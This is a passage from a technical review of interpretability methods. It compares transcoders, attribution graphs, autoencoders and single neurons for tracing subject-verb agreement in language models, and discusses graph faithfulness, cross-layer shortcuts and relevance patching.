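| Model | Sentence type | Plural removed | Plural added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
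| | Across a relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | Within a relative clause | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | Across a relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | Within a relative clause | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Across a prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | Across a relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | Within a relative clause | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Each model has one plural feature that comes first in all three sentence types, so the start of the circuit generalises well even though the later routes differ. The larger models had almost no singular features, with one exception in Llama. But removing the plural had a stronger effect than adding it only in Pythia and Gemma, while the opposite was true in Llama.

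The ten plural-detecting neurons in pythia-1b fit this pattern. The Qwen3 models seemed to treat "are" as the default when completing sentences like "Now there is 1 dog", but those sentences all began with a plural, so the default may depend on the context. Evidence from the initial token vectors can't show how Gemma and Llama handle number in later layers.

### What one graph can leave out

If the model treats singular as the default, a graph of "The key on the cabinets" may contain no singular feature at "key". The path to "is" would then look like a general prediction that a verb comes next. A researcher could mistake this for a transcoder failure, when the model actually predicts "is" because no plural feature was active at "key".

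Suppression can be invisible even to someone who compares both sentences of a pair. On Pythia's two-step route, a plural noun suppresses a feature at the next word that is more active for singular subjects. That feature in turn suppresses 4:attn:429, so the plural promotes a plural verb by removing an obstacle. In an idealised version, each feature is either on or off:

| Feature | Plural subject | Singular subject |
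|---|---|---|
| Plural noun, at the subject | on | off |
| Singular signal, at the next word | off | on |
| Plural verb, at the last word | on | off |

An attribution graph has an edge between two features only if both are active. The first and second features are never active together, and neither are the second and third, so neither graph has either edge. TWERA would also set both edges to zero. Real features are often weakly active instead of fully off, which would leave traces of the chain. These features also belong to attention outputs, which an ordinary transcoder graph doesn't split into features. But a transcoder could contain a similar chain, and a researcher would have to add the inactive features to the graph to see it.

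Labels based on one sentence are uncertain as well. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, using a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. One feature was active on "is" and looked like a detector for that word. In related prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", and much more strongly than in the original prompt. The feature promotes the word "capital" and is not specific to "is".

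They also tested whether groups of features found this way work across prompts. They suppressed the features for one state and its cities and boosted those for another. With the best combination of features and strength for each pair, Gemma named the new state's capital in 72.8 percent of 2,450 cases. The success rate was 18.9 percent when the task was to name a painter. Features found in one prompt can therefore work in another, but the success rate varies widely even between similar tasks.

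### A test across sentence types

Marks and colleagues found that the circuits for prepositional phrases and relative clauses share most of their features. Circuits can share features without sharing connections, and transcoders make it possible to compare the connections directly. The weights are the same for every sentence, so any difference in connections between sentences must come from activations, attention or normalisation.

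The earlier invented example shows what such a comparison could look like. "Plural noun" has an activation of 3 at "keys" in all three sentences below. Its weight to "expect a plural verb" is 0.3 at the same position, 1 through one head and, let's say, 2 through two heads in a row. Leaving out normalisation, it contributes the following amounts at the last word:

| Route | The keys | The keys on the cabinet | The keys that the man lost |
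|---|---|---|---|
| Same position | 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 | | |
| From "keys" to the last word | | 0.6 × 3 × 1 = 1.8 | 0.2 × 3 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Through "on" or "that" | | 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 × 2 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Total | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

The numbers before the 3 are attention weights. The two longer sentences have similar totals but different main routes. Someone who saw only the graph of "The keys on the cabinet" might wrongly conclude that grammatical number also goes straight from the subject to the verb in the sentence with the relative clause.

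A proper test would use many sentence pairs of each type, with nouns for both people and objects, and trace the difference between singular and plural forms across many verbs. The researcher would take every connection that matters in at least one sentence and compute its strength in all the others, including those where one of its features is inactive. Comparing pruned graphs wouldn't be enough, because a connection can fall just below the pruning threshold in one sentence and just above it in another.

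| Result in a new sentence type | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both features active, similar contribution | The connection works in both types |
| Both features active, different attention | The number takes another route |
| Only the earlier feature active | Other inputs keep the later feature off |
| Earlier feature inactive | It responds only to certain nouns or sentences |

The last result should be interpreted carefully because a transcoder may split one concept into several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specific features. The model could therefore use different "plural verb" features with the same function for two sentence types, so researchers should compare groups of similar features as well as single ones.

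Finally, the researcher would swap the earlier feature's value between the singular and plural sentences in the original model, testing each sentence type separately and without freezing attention. If the later feature and the verb preference change in all three types, the connection is probably part of a general agreement mechanism. If they change only when a prepositional phrase comes before the verb, the graph of "The keys on the cabinet" describes a mechanism for that kind of sentence.

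## How far do the graphs match the model's own steps?

Attribution graphs predict fairly well what happens a layer or two after a feature changes, but they become much less reliable over more layers. They can also leave out steps that the model takes. This is a particular risk with cross-layer transcoders, because their training favours replacing a chain of steps with several direct links. Almost none of this evidence comes from tests of agreement. The measurements below use ordinary text, arithmetic, dates, software licences and a small logic problem, so any conclusion about agreement in phrases like "The keys on the cabinet" is an inference.

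### Three questions about a match

Whether a graph is faithful can mean three different things. Ameisen and colleagues measured all of them, mainly on their 18-layer research model.

| Question | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Does the replacement model predict the same next word? | In 50 percent of cases | Fairly hard prompts from ordinary text |
| How much of the graph runs through features instead of error nodes? | Replacement score 0.61, completeness 0.80 | One sentence about telephone interviews |
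| Do interventions on the real model have the predicted effects? | Rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects | 20 prompts |

The first result depends heavily on the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the most likely next word matched in 98.7 percent of cases for the smallest Qwen3 model, but on a narrow set of prompts about an AI agent's memory, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had removed the easy cases. An agreement test would need sentences with attractors to avoid easy cases, since a replacement model that copied the number of the last noun would match the original on most sentences without them.

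Even a perfect match of outputs would leave the third question open. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching outputs tests behaviour, and two mechanisms that always give the same output pass that test equally well.

Completeness falls when researchers prune a graph to make it readable. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues counted pruned nodes as errors and found that completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. On some prompts, error nodes hide almost all of the computation. When a user sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Even a low share of errors doesn't prove that the features are right.

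### Why exact edges are not enough

The edges into each feature add up exactly to its input, but only in the local replacement model, which matches the original by construction. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same ordered list by different steps. A transcoder is more constrained than a sorting algorithm because it has to reproduce every layer's output, not just the final result. Olah shows that matching these outputs still doesn't rule out a different mechanism, even for a single layer.

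His example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

yⱼ = ReLU(xⱼ) + ReLU(−xⱼ)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned exactly these features. Olah then made 5 percent of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned a feature that responded to this one input and produced all three outputs. This is sparser, because one feature is active instead of three, but the original layer contains nothing like it.

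For example, with made-up constants, the new feature might compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and add the result to each of the three outputs. On the repeated input, both the layer and the feature give (1, 1, 1). If x₁ rises to 1.1, the layer gives (1.1, 1, 1) and the feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The graph of the repeated input would have edges from x₂ and x₃ to the first output, although neither affects that output in the layer.

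A transcoder might have a separate feature for a frequent phrase such as "people are", even if the model treats "people" like any other plural noun when predicting the verb. The graph would then make it look as if the model had memorised the phrase.

Olah's proposed fix is to train the transcoder to match the layer's slopes as well as its outputs. These slopes make up the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The full table takes a lot of computation, but comparing how the layer and the transcoder respond to random small changes gives the same penalty on average. In the toy problem, this training removed the memorised feature, though some other features remained slightly inaccurate. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where neurons used for several concepts add small slopes that belong to none of the active features.

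Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's slopes matched the MLP's mainly through features that closely resemble single neurons. For the other features, the transcoder may well produce a similar output in a different way than the MLP does.

### What interventions confirm

Ameisen and colleagues examined the third question in three ways. First, they switched off each feature in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted this change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did. They also measured how much switching off each feature changed later features, which gave the correlation of 0.72. A correlation of 1 would mean that the graph ranks all pairs of features correctly by the size of the effect.

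This second test ignores the signs of effects, so a graph could score well even if it showed suppression as promotion. It could then show an attractor helping "are" when the attractor actually helps "is", or the reverse.

The third test made the same small change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared their responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. They diverged considerably over further layers, more in size than in direction. Larger transcoders matched the original's direction slightly less well. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine similarities, and their error was smaller after one layer but then grew somewhat faster.

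These results apply poorly to agreement circuits, which tend to be long. The one in pythia-1b runs from layer 1 to layer 15. The test also held attention fixed in both models, so it did not capture changes in which noun a head attends to.

In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually saw effects in the predicted direction, but the details were sometimes wrong. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in the sum 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as expected if it had added 9 to itself in the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The interventions were also quite coarse. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often to negative values, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect.

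Some tests are almost certain to confirm the graph. Suppose a graph has the chain "plural subject" → "plural verb" → "are". Suppressing the first feature removes its decoder vector from the residual stream, which is the input to the "plural verb" encoder. With attention frozen, the activation of "plural verb" must fall by roughly the edge's weight, because that weight is calculated from the same two vectors. It is more informative to measure whether the model's preference for "are" also falls. By this standard, the best evidence on anything close to agreement is the test on "a" and "an" in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where freezing the later features greatly weakened the effect.

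### A chain rewritten as direct links

A missing step is harder to notice than a wrong number. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, demonstrates the problem on a small model whose circuit is known because the researchers set its weights by hand. The model has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

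XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons, the second has one, and there is no attention:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e, g and i are all 1. If c and d are equal instead, e is still 1 but g is not, so i is 0. The second layer therefore depends on the results of the first.

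The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features per layer for the cross-layer one. Both reproduced the model's outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder recovered the two steps, with second-layer features that respond to e, f, g and h. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder had no active features in the second layer and used eight features in the first layer as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the results for both layers at once. The other four recognised pairs of equal inputs.

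A graph built from this transcoder links the inputs to e, f, g and h, and separately to i. It has no link from e, f, g or h to i. But the model itself cannot compute i if the connection between the two layers is cut.

### Why sparsity favours the shortcut

Both solutions reproduce the outputs equally well, so the sparsity penalty determines which one training favors. In the original recipe, the penalty on an active feature grows with the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all its decoder vectors. If a feature has a decoder of length 1 for each of N layers, that combined length is √N. For nine layers it is 3, while nine separate features with one decoder each would have a total length of 9. The tanh in the penalty levels off, so additional length increases the penalty even less.

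TopK transcoders have no such penalty. A feature counts once towards their limit on active features, whether its decoders write to one layer or to thirty.

A lookup table needs more features overall than a chain does, because it needs an entry for every combination of inputs. This should discourage shortcuts when there are many combinations, but less so in a large transcoder, which has room for many rarely active entries. The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because it applies to the features active on a given word and not to the size of the dictionary.

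### The same shortcut at "keys"

An invented model shows how this could affect agreement. It handles the last word of a text in three steps, in the MLPs of layers 2, 6 and 12:

plural noun = n

plural subject = ReLU(plural noun − p)

plural verb = ReLU(2 × plural subject − 1)

Here n is 1 if the word is a plural noun, and p is 1 if a preposition came before it. An attention head has already supplied p by layer 2. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce all three MLP outputs with two features in layer 2:

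F = ReLU(n − p), which writes "plural noun" to layer 2, "plural subject" to layer 6 and "plural verb" to layer 12

G = ReLU(n + p − 1), which writes only "plural noun" to layer 2

| Text | Plural noun | Plural subject | Plural verb | Active transcoder feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 1 | 1 | 1 | F |
| The cabinet near the keys | 1 | 0 | 0 | G |
| The key | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row and uses at most one active feature. For "The keys", the graph runs from "keys" to F and from F to "are". A researcher would probably label F "plural noun" and conclude that the model goes from noun to verb in one step.

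Interventions on the original model could correct this, but only if they target the middle of the chain:

| Removed from the original model | Real value of "plural verb" | Value the graph predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Plural noun, in layer 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural subject, in layer 6 | 0 | 1 |

Removing the noun signal can't distinguish the two accounts, because the result is the same under both. Suppressing F itself would be misleading. F has a decoder for layer 12, so an intervention across layers 2 to 12 would remove "plural verb" directly and make the wrong graph appear correct.

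The graph has no "plural subject" feature to remove, so the researcher has to find that signal another way, such as using a per-layer transcoder or looking for neurons that respond differently to "keys" in the first two texts. The cleanest version of the test subtracts the signal only from the input of layer 12. If "plural verb" then disappears, layer 12 was using the result of layer 6. If "plural verb" barely changes, the layers may be adding to the same signal independently, and a single cross-layer feature would be a fair description.

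A cross-layer feature is less likely to skip steps that happen at different words. In "The keys on the cabinet", F can affect later layers only at "keys", because a cross-layer feature has no decoders for other words. It could still absorb the "plural subject" step, but the "plural verb" step happens at "cabinet" and needs a feature there. A shortcut can also fail if it starts too early. If the information about the preposition reached "keys" only in layer 4, no feature in layer 2 could use it, and a shortcut from layer 2 would fail on "The cabinet near the keys". The risk of a shortcut is therefore greatest when steps follow one another at the same word and no new information arrives between them.

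### Where the two kinds of transcoder disagree

Nobody knows the true circuits of real language models, so the ICML paper offers only indirect evidence about them. If cross-layer transcoders collapse chains, they should have too many active features in early layers. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had roughly the same number in each layer, although the researchers trained all of their layers together to make the comparison fair.

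Graphs for Gemma-2-2B showed a similar contrast over several dozen prompts. Every part of the network contributed about equally to the most likely next word with per-layer transcoders, while nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers with the cross-layer transcoder.

The most detailed case is about verb forms, though not agreement. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The per-layer graph had one group of features for words like "sell" and "sale", and another that promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. The second group was active in 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and in none of 20 control texts. Reversing this group at moderate strength changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on a made-up licence. The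 researchers found no counterpart to the group in the cross-layer graph, where the features for "sell" connected mostly to features in the first two layers.

The two graphs support conflicting conclusions. The per-layer graph suggests that Gemma applies general grammar and adds a memorised correction, while the cross-layer graph suggests that it has only memorised the licence. If the graphs for "The keys are" differed in a similar way, they would support conflicting conclusions about whether the model has an agreement rule.

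Ameisen and colleagues noticed a smaller case in their Copenhagen prompt. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph shows none of this interaction.

Per-layer transcoders can also introduce mechanisms that the model doesn't use, since Olah's memorised feature appeared in a transcoder for a single layer. Gemma may have memorised the licence, in which case the per-layer graph contains steps that don't matter. Lindsey and colleagues found shortcuts in the per-layer Dallas graph too, so a direct link isn't suspicious in itself. The intervention on the present-tense features is the strongest evidence against the cross-layer graph, because it shows that a signal missing from that graph can change the verb form in the original model.

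### A task with a known circuit

One way around the lack of known circuits is to choose a task that researchers have already studied by other means. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, did this with GPT-2 small and the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons in this model that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the starting year. Dunefsky and colleagues had also studied the task with per-layer transcoders.

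Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, of which an average of 79 were active per token. The replacement model's next token matched GPT-2's 59 percent of the time. Goodfire selected the most influential features from the graph of a single prompt, then measured how much each one directly promotes every possible end year for about 100 starting years.

| What the feature promotes | When it is active |
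|---|---|
| End years above about 12, most strongly above 60 | For nearly any starting year |
| End years from about 10 to 30 | Starting years 6 to 14 |
| End years around 11 | Starting year 11 only |
| Low end years, the opposite of what the task needs | Starting years below 27 |
| Even end years | Odd starting years |

The features are clearly relevant, and they were found without the hand-designed experiments of the 2023 study. But they describe a different computation. Some of the most influential features hardly depend on the starting year, so the first would promote 62 even after 1790. Others apply to such a small range that they look like entries in a lookup table. The feature for even numbers seems to be a general feature for opposites, since it is also active in phrases like "pros and cons".

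Goodfire suggests that selecting features over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from the way sparse transcoders have to represent a computation. The comparison can't settle this, because it measures each feature's direct contribution to the output, not the effect of removing the feature from GPT-2. For agreement, the equivalent warning sign would be separate features for "keys are", "dogs are" and "children are" in a model whose own neurons respond to plurals in general.

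### Objections and possible fixes

In the online discussion of the collapsed chains, one reader argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reader suggested testing the logic model on inputs other than 1 and −1. A simplified version of the shortcut shows what such a test could find:

i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

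The shortcut gives the right value of i for all 16 training inputs. But if a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are 0, the original model computes e = 2 and i = 1, while all four terms of the shortcut are 0.

Georg Lange, one of the researchers, welcomed the idea but considered faithfulness a stronger requirement. Two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. They would give the same output for every input, but intervening on their intermediate results would show that their circuits differ.

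Another reader asked whether the missing step matters if a single layer can solve the logic problem, and suspected that the licence example was just one feature that this transcoder had missed. Lange replied that a transcoder is meant to show how the original model solved the problem, and that the original used two steps. He thought the training objective encourages transcoders to leave out middle steps. The argument needs more cases, and he said the group was working on them.

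The most direct fix would be to penalize each layer's decoder separately, so that the penalty for contributing to nine layers is 9 instead of 3. The researchers had not trained a transcoder this way. A reader who tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers and found the penalty harder to calibrate.

Another proposal would let each feature contribute only to the next few layers, for example five, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. In the invented agreement model, this limit would stop F from reaching layer 12, but F could still absorb the "plural subject" step in layer 6. A third proposal would reward features whose activity follows that of real neurons. No one has yet shown that any of these proposals restores a missing step in a language model.

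### Sharing active features across layers

The Qwen3-8B transcoder that Zhuo and colleagues published in November 2026 uses a method called Cross-Layer TopK. For each token, an ordinary TopK version allows ten active features in each of the 36 layers, while theirs selects the 360 strongest across all layers. Lindsey and colleagues tried a similar idea in 2025, with promising early results.

The middle layers are the hardest to reproduce, and most of them received 12 to 14 active features. The last layer received fewer than one on average. The share of the MLP outputs' variance that the transcoder failed to reproduce fell from 27.64 to 27.07 percent. The replacement score rose by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008. These are modest gains on the second of the three questions, and they come from ordinary text. Zhuo and colleagues didn't test interventions, so the results don't address the third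 question.

The method also does not remove the incentive for shortcuts. Layer 3 received 13.8 active features although it is easy to reproduce. Zhuo and colleagues connect this to the finding that early features can contribute to later layers with little penalty. The selection rule may strengthen this tendency because it ranks each feature by its activation times the combined length of its decoders, which favors features that contribute to many layers.

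For agreement, the last layers are the main concern. Cross-Layer TopK reproduced the first 27 layers better than the version with ten features in each layer did, but it reproduced the last nine worse. In pythia-1b, the neurons that affect the choice between verb forms are in the last two layers. If Qwen3-8B makes that choice equally late, features from earlier layers would stand in for much of the computation there, and a graph could show information about the plural reaching the last layers without showing how it leads the model to choose "are".

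## Do transcoders describe agreement better than autoencoders or single neurons?

Nobody knows yet, because no one appears to have published a test of transcoders on the agreement benchmark. Two studies from 2026 make it less likely that transcoders would outperform the other two by much. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of single neurons account for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about as well as autoencoder circuits of the same size. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features closely resemble single neurons, especially in late layers. Transcoders still have some advantages, mainly fixed connection weights and features that are easier to interpret when weakly active.

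### Which numbers count as neurons

Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B computes 14,336 activations, one per neuron, and then multiplies them by a matrix to get 4,096 outputs. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier circuit studies treated these outputs as the neurons when comparing neurons with learned features. This affects the comparison by Marks and colleagues, in which agreement circuits in Pythia-70M needed far more neurons than features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* still repeated the figures from that comparison in September 2026.

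The choice between neurons and output entries matters because the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. This encourages the model to give single neurons distinct roles, and nothing similar applies to single output entries. Suppose one neuron detects plural nouns and has the output weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, 0.2). With an activation of 2, it adds (1, −0.6, 1.6, 0.4) to the residual stream. A circuit of neurons needs one node for this signal, while a circuit of output entries needs four, each of which also contains contributions from every other neuron in the layer.

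Arora and colleagues compared kinds of nodes on the four sentence types of the agreement benchmark. They ranked all nodes of one kind by their estimated effect on the logit difference, kept the highest-ranked, and ablated the rest. They tested neurons and the entries of the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream. For the last three, they also tested autoencoders with eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

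Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries with the same faithfulness and completeness. The factor was the same in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits may be smaller because a few neurons have very large estimated effects, so fewer are needed to reach a given total. The most important neurons are also spread over many layers, while the most important output entries are nearly all in the last two.

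### How RelP estimates the effect of a neuron

This first comparison ranked nodes by integrated gradients, and neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features. Ranking nodes by relevance patching (RelP) instead removed the difference. Like the earlier gradient estimates, RelP multiplies the difference in a node's activation between the two sentences by a slope, but it takes the slope from a simplified copy of the model. This copy fixes the attention weights, the normalisation factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity at their values on the original sentence. An attribution graph uses a similar freeze, but RelP keeps the model's own neurons. RelP uses the simplified copy only for the estimate, and the final test of the circuit uses the original model.

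Gated MLPs need one more correction. A gated neuron multiplies two totals, g and h, both computed from the same input, and a factor s from the nonlinearity:

activation = s × g × h

In an invented example, s is fixed at 1 and two sources add to the totals:

| Source | Adds to g | Adds to h | Input times slope | Half of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | 1 | 1 | 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5 | 2.5 |
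| Everything else | 2 | 1 | 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 | 3.5 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 12 | 6 |

The activation is 3 × 2 = 6, but the contributions add up to 12 because every source gets credit once through g and once through h. RelP halves the slope whenever it passes through such a product. Without this rule, the credit would double at every gated MLP on the way back to the input.

*RelP* compared these estimates with the real effects from activation patching, on a task of predicting which of two people receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for a plain gradient. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. On agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found autoencoder circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with one backward pass instead of ten. But explaining half of the behaviour there still took about 1,500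 neurons, so the better ranking alone didn't remove the gap in that model.

### About 200 neurons

With RelP, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama 3.1 8B using about 200 of its 458,752 neurons. RelP also slightly improved the circuits of MLP autoencoder features, but they still didn't outperform neuron circuits. The autoencoder circuits had the advantage that they could include error nodes, whereas neurons have no errors.

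The scores cover only part of the agreement mechanism. The test averages MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads running, so it doesn't show whether the 200 neurons account for how the plural number gets from "keys" to "cabinet". The sentences used to test a circuit also follow the same templates as those used to find it. Yao and colleagues included a head in their 18-neuron circuit for pythia-1b, but they don't regard the circuit as complete, because a second head and neurons at the preposition also carry number.

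For agreement across a prepositional phrase, Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons in a larger circuit of 500 nodes. They describe the following ones by the texts that activate them most:

| Neuron | Important at | Responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, no. 4140 | Subject and preposition | Plural nouns in several languages |
| Layer 19, no. 12056 | Subject, preposition and last word | Plural subjects in English, with a negative activation |
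| Layer 29, no. 10537 | Last word | Places just before a form of "be", in several languages |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | Last word | Ends of joined names such as "Chen and Sandino" |

The neurons at the subject and the preposition are mostly in middle layers and respond to whether nouns are singular or plural, while those at the last word are mostly in late layers and affect the verb. This fits the evidence from the Pythia models that some of the information about the subject's number passes through the preposition. The neuron for joined names is interesting because "Chen and Sandino" is a plural subject without a plural noun. This neuron resembles the feature for the ends of plural subjects in the published graph of "The keys on the cabinet", though that graph is of a different model.

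However, these neurons are not easy to interpret. The neuron for joined names also has negative activations on plural nouns and verbs in German and Ukrainian. The automatic label for the plural-subject neuron refers to the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"), and the label for the plural-noun neuron refers to words for qualities or categories. Someone with only these labels would probably miss both neurons' connection to agreement.

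### Connections between neurons

A list of neurons is not yet a circuit, so Arora and colleagues also tested the edges. They took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections per sentence, and scored each connection by

flow from s to t = (contribution of s to t ÷ activation of t) × effect of t on the logit difference

In the example above, the plural noun contributes 2.5 to the neuron's activation of 6. If that neuron's effect on the logit difference is 1.2, the flow is 2.5 ÷ 6 × 1.2 = 0.5.

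The best version of the method counted only direct effects, by blocking every path through a third neuron. It reached more than 80 percent faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, and did better than integrated gradients and a version of RelP that included indirect paths. This supports tracing direct effects, as attribution graphs do. But 100,000 edges are too many for a person to read, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even the list of neurons in a fairly complete circuit is too long to interpret without a good way of grouping them.

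### The comparison leaves out transcoders

All the learned features in these agreement tests come from autoencoders. The appendices to Arora and colleagues' paper add two Gemma models, another ablation method and three more tasks, but no agreement tests with either kind of transcoder. The result therefore weakens the case for autoencoders but leaves open whether transcoder features would need fewer or more nodes than neurons do.

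Other tasks offer some indirect evidence. Ameisen and colleagues found cross-layer transcoders better than neurons, but they chose the neurons by activation alone. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP to trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons and picked out 23 by hand. These fell into the same six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", as the published cross-layer transcoder features. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. The published features came from a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the comparison shows that neurons can give a similar account, but not which account is better.

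### Transcoder features that resemble neurons

Whether transcoders would describe agreement better than neurons depends partly on how much their features differ from neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 public transcoders with the neurons in the same layer. A gated neuron has two input weight vectors, so they took its input direction to be the sum of the two when its activation is positive and their difference when it is negative, and treated the two signs as separate units. They counted a feature as a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder match the input and output directions of the same neuron, each with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

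In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma 3 4B's residual stream, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a value of 0.7 is not due to chance. But it doesn't mean that the feature and the neuron are the same, because only about half of the feature vector's squared length lies along the neuron's direction. Their activity agrees better than this suggests. In one layer of this model, a typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron, mostly when the neuron was strongly active.

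The table gives the share of neuron features at a threshold of 0.6. The first two columns are for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, and the last two are for attribution graphs pruned to 25 features per token.

| Transcoder | In the dictionary | Among active features | In graphs, early third | In graphs, late third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 16% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 15% | 56% |
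| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 15% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.3% | 56.6% | 27% | 46% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 28.7% | 49.3% | 11% | 45% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 13.0% | 38.0% | 11% | 38% |

Neuron features are a minority in every dictionary, but they are active far more often than other features. The graphs come from short pieces of ordinary text, not from sentences that test grammatical agreement.

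### Are the other features real?

Shabalin and Piotrowski doubt that the remaining features reflect the model's own computation. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features alone matched the MLP's slopes as well as the whole transcoder, with a similarity of about 0.3, while all other features together reached only 0.05. In their own TopK transcoders, many of the other features also stayed close to their random starting values.

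However, their results for JumpReLU transcoders are less clear. Two transcoders from separate training runs, with about 262,000 features each, had about 67,000 features in common, of which only about 13,000 were neuron features. The researchers don't explain why the other shared features appeared in both runs. The share of neuron features also depends on how the encoders are initialized. When the researchers started a transcoder's encoders at the neurons' directions, 92 percent ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11 percent after a random start.

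The closest to a direct comparison on one task comes from addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, and switching these off lowers accuracy from about 94 to 23.6 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, and removing them lowered accuracy to 30.6 percent. Removing only the 63 features that resembled neurons lowered it to 75.2 percent, and removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The transcoder therefore needed about three times as many units for a slightly smaller effect. Addition may be an unusually good case for neurons, though, because researchers chose it for its already clear neuron circuit.

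### What a match would mean for an agreement graph

If the "plural verb" feature in a graph of "The keys on the cabinet" matched a neuron, a researcher could test it without relying on the transcoder by switching off that neuron in the original model and checking whether "are" becomes less likely. The feature would also be more likely to reappear if the transcoder were retrained. But a graph made only of such features would add little to a graph of neurons.

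The pattern across layers suggests that features for the subject's number may match single neurons less often than features for the verb form. In Llama 3.1 8B and pythia-1b, the neurons that affect the verb form are in late layers, where neuron features are common. Features for the subject's number could be in early or middle layers, where matches are often rarer. A "plural subject" feature without a match could be a useful combination of several neurons or a by-product of training, and its label wouldn't show which. Researchers could check existing graphs for matches by comparing each feature's vectors with the neurons of its layer, without running the model on new sentences.

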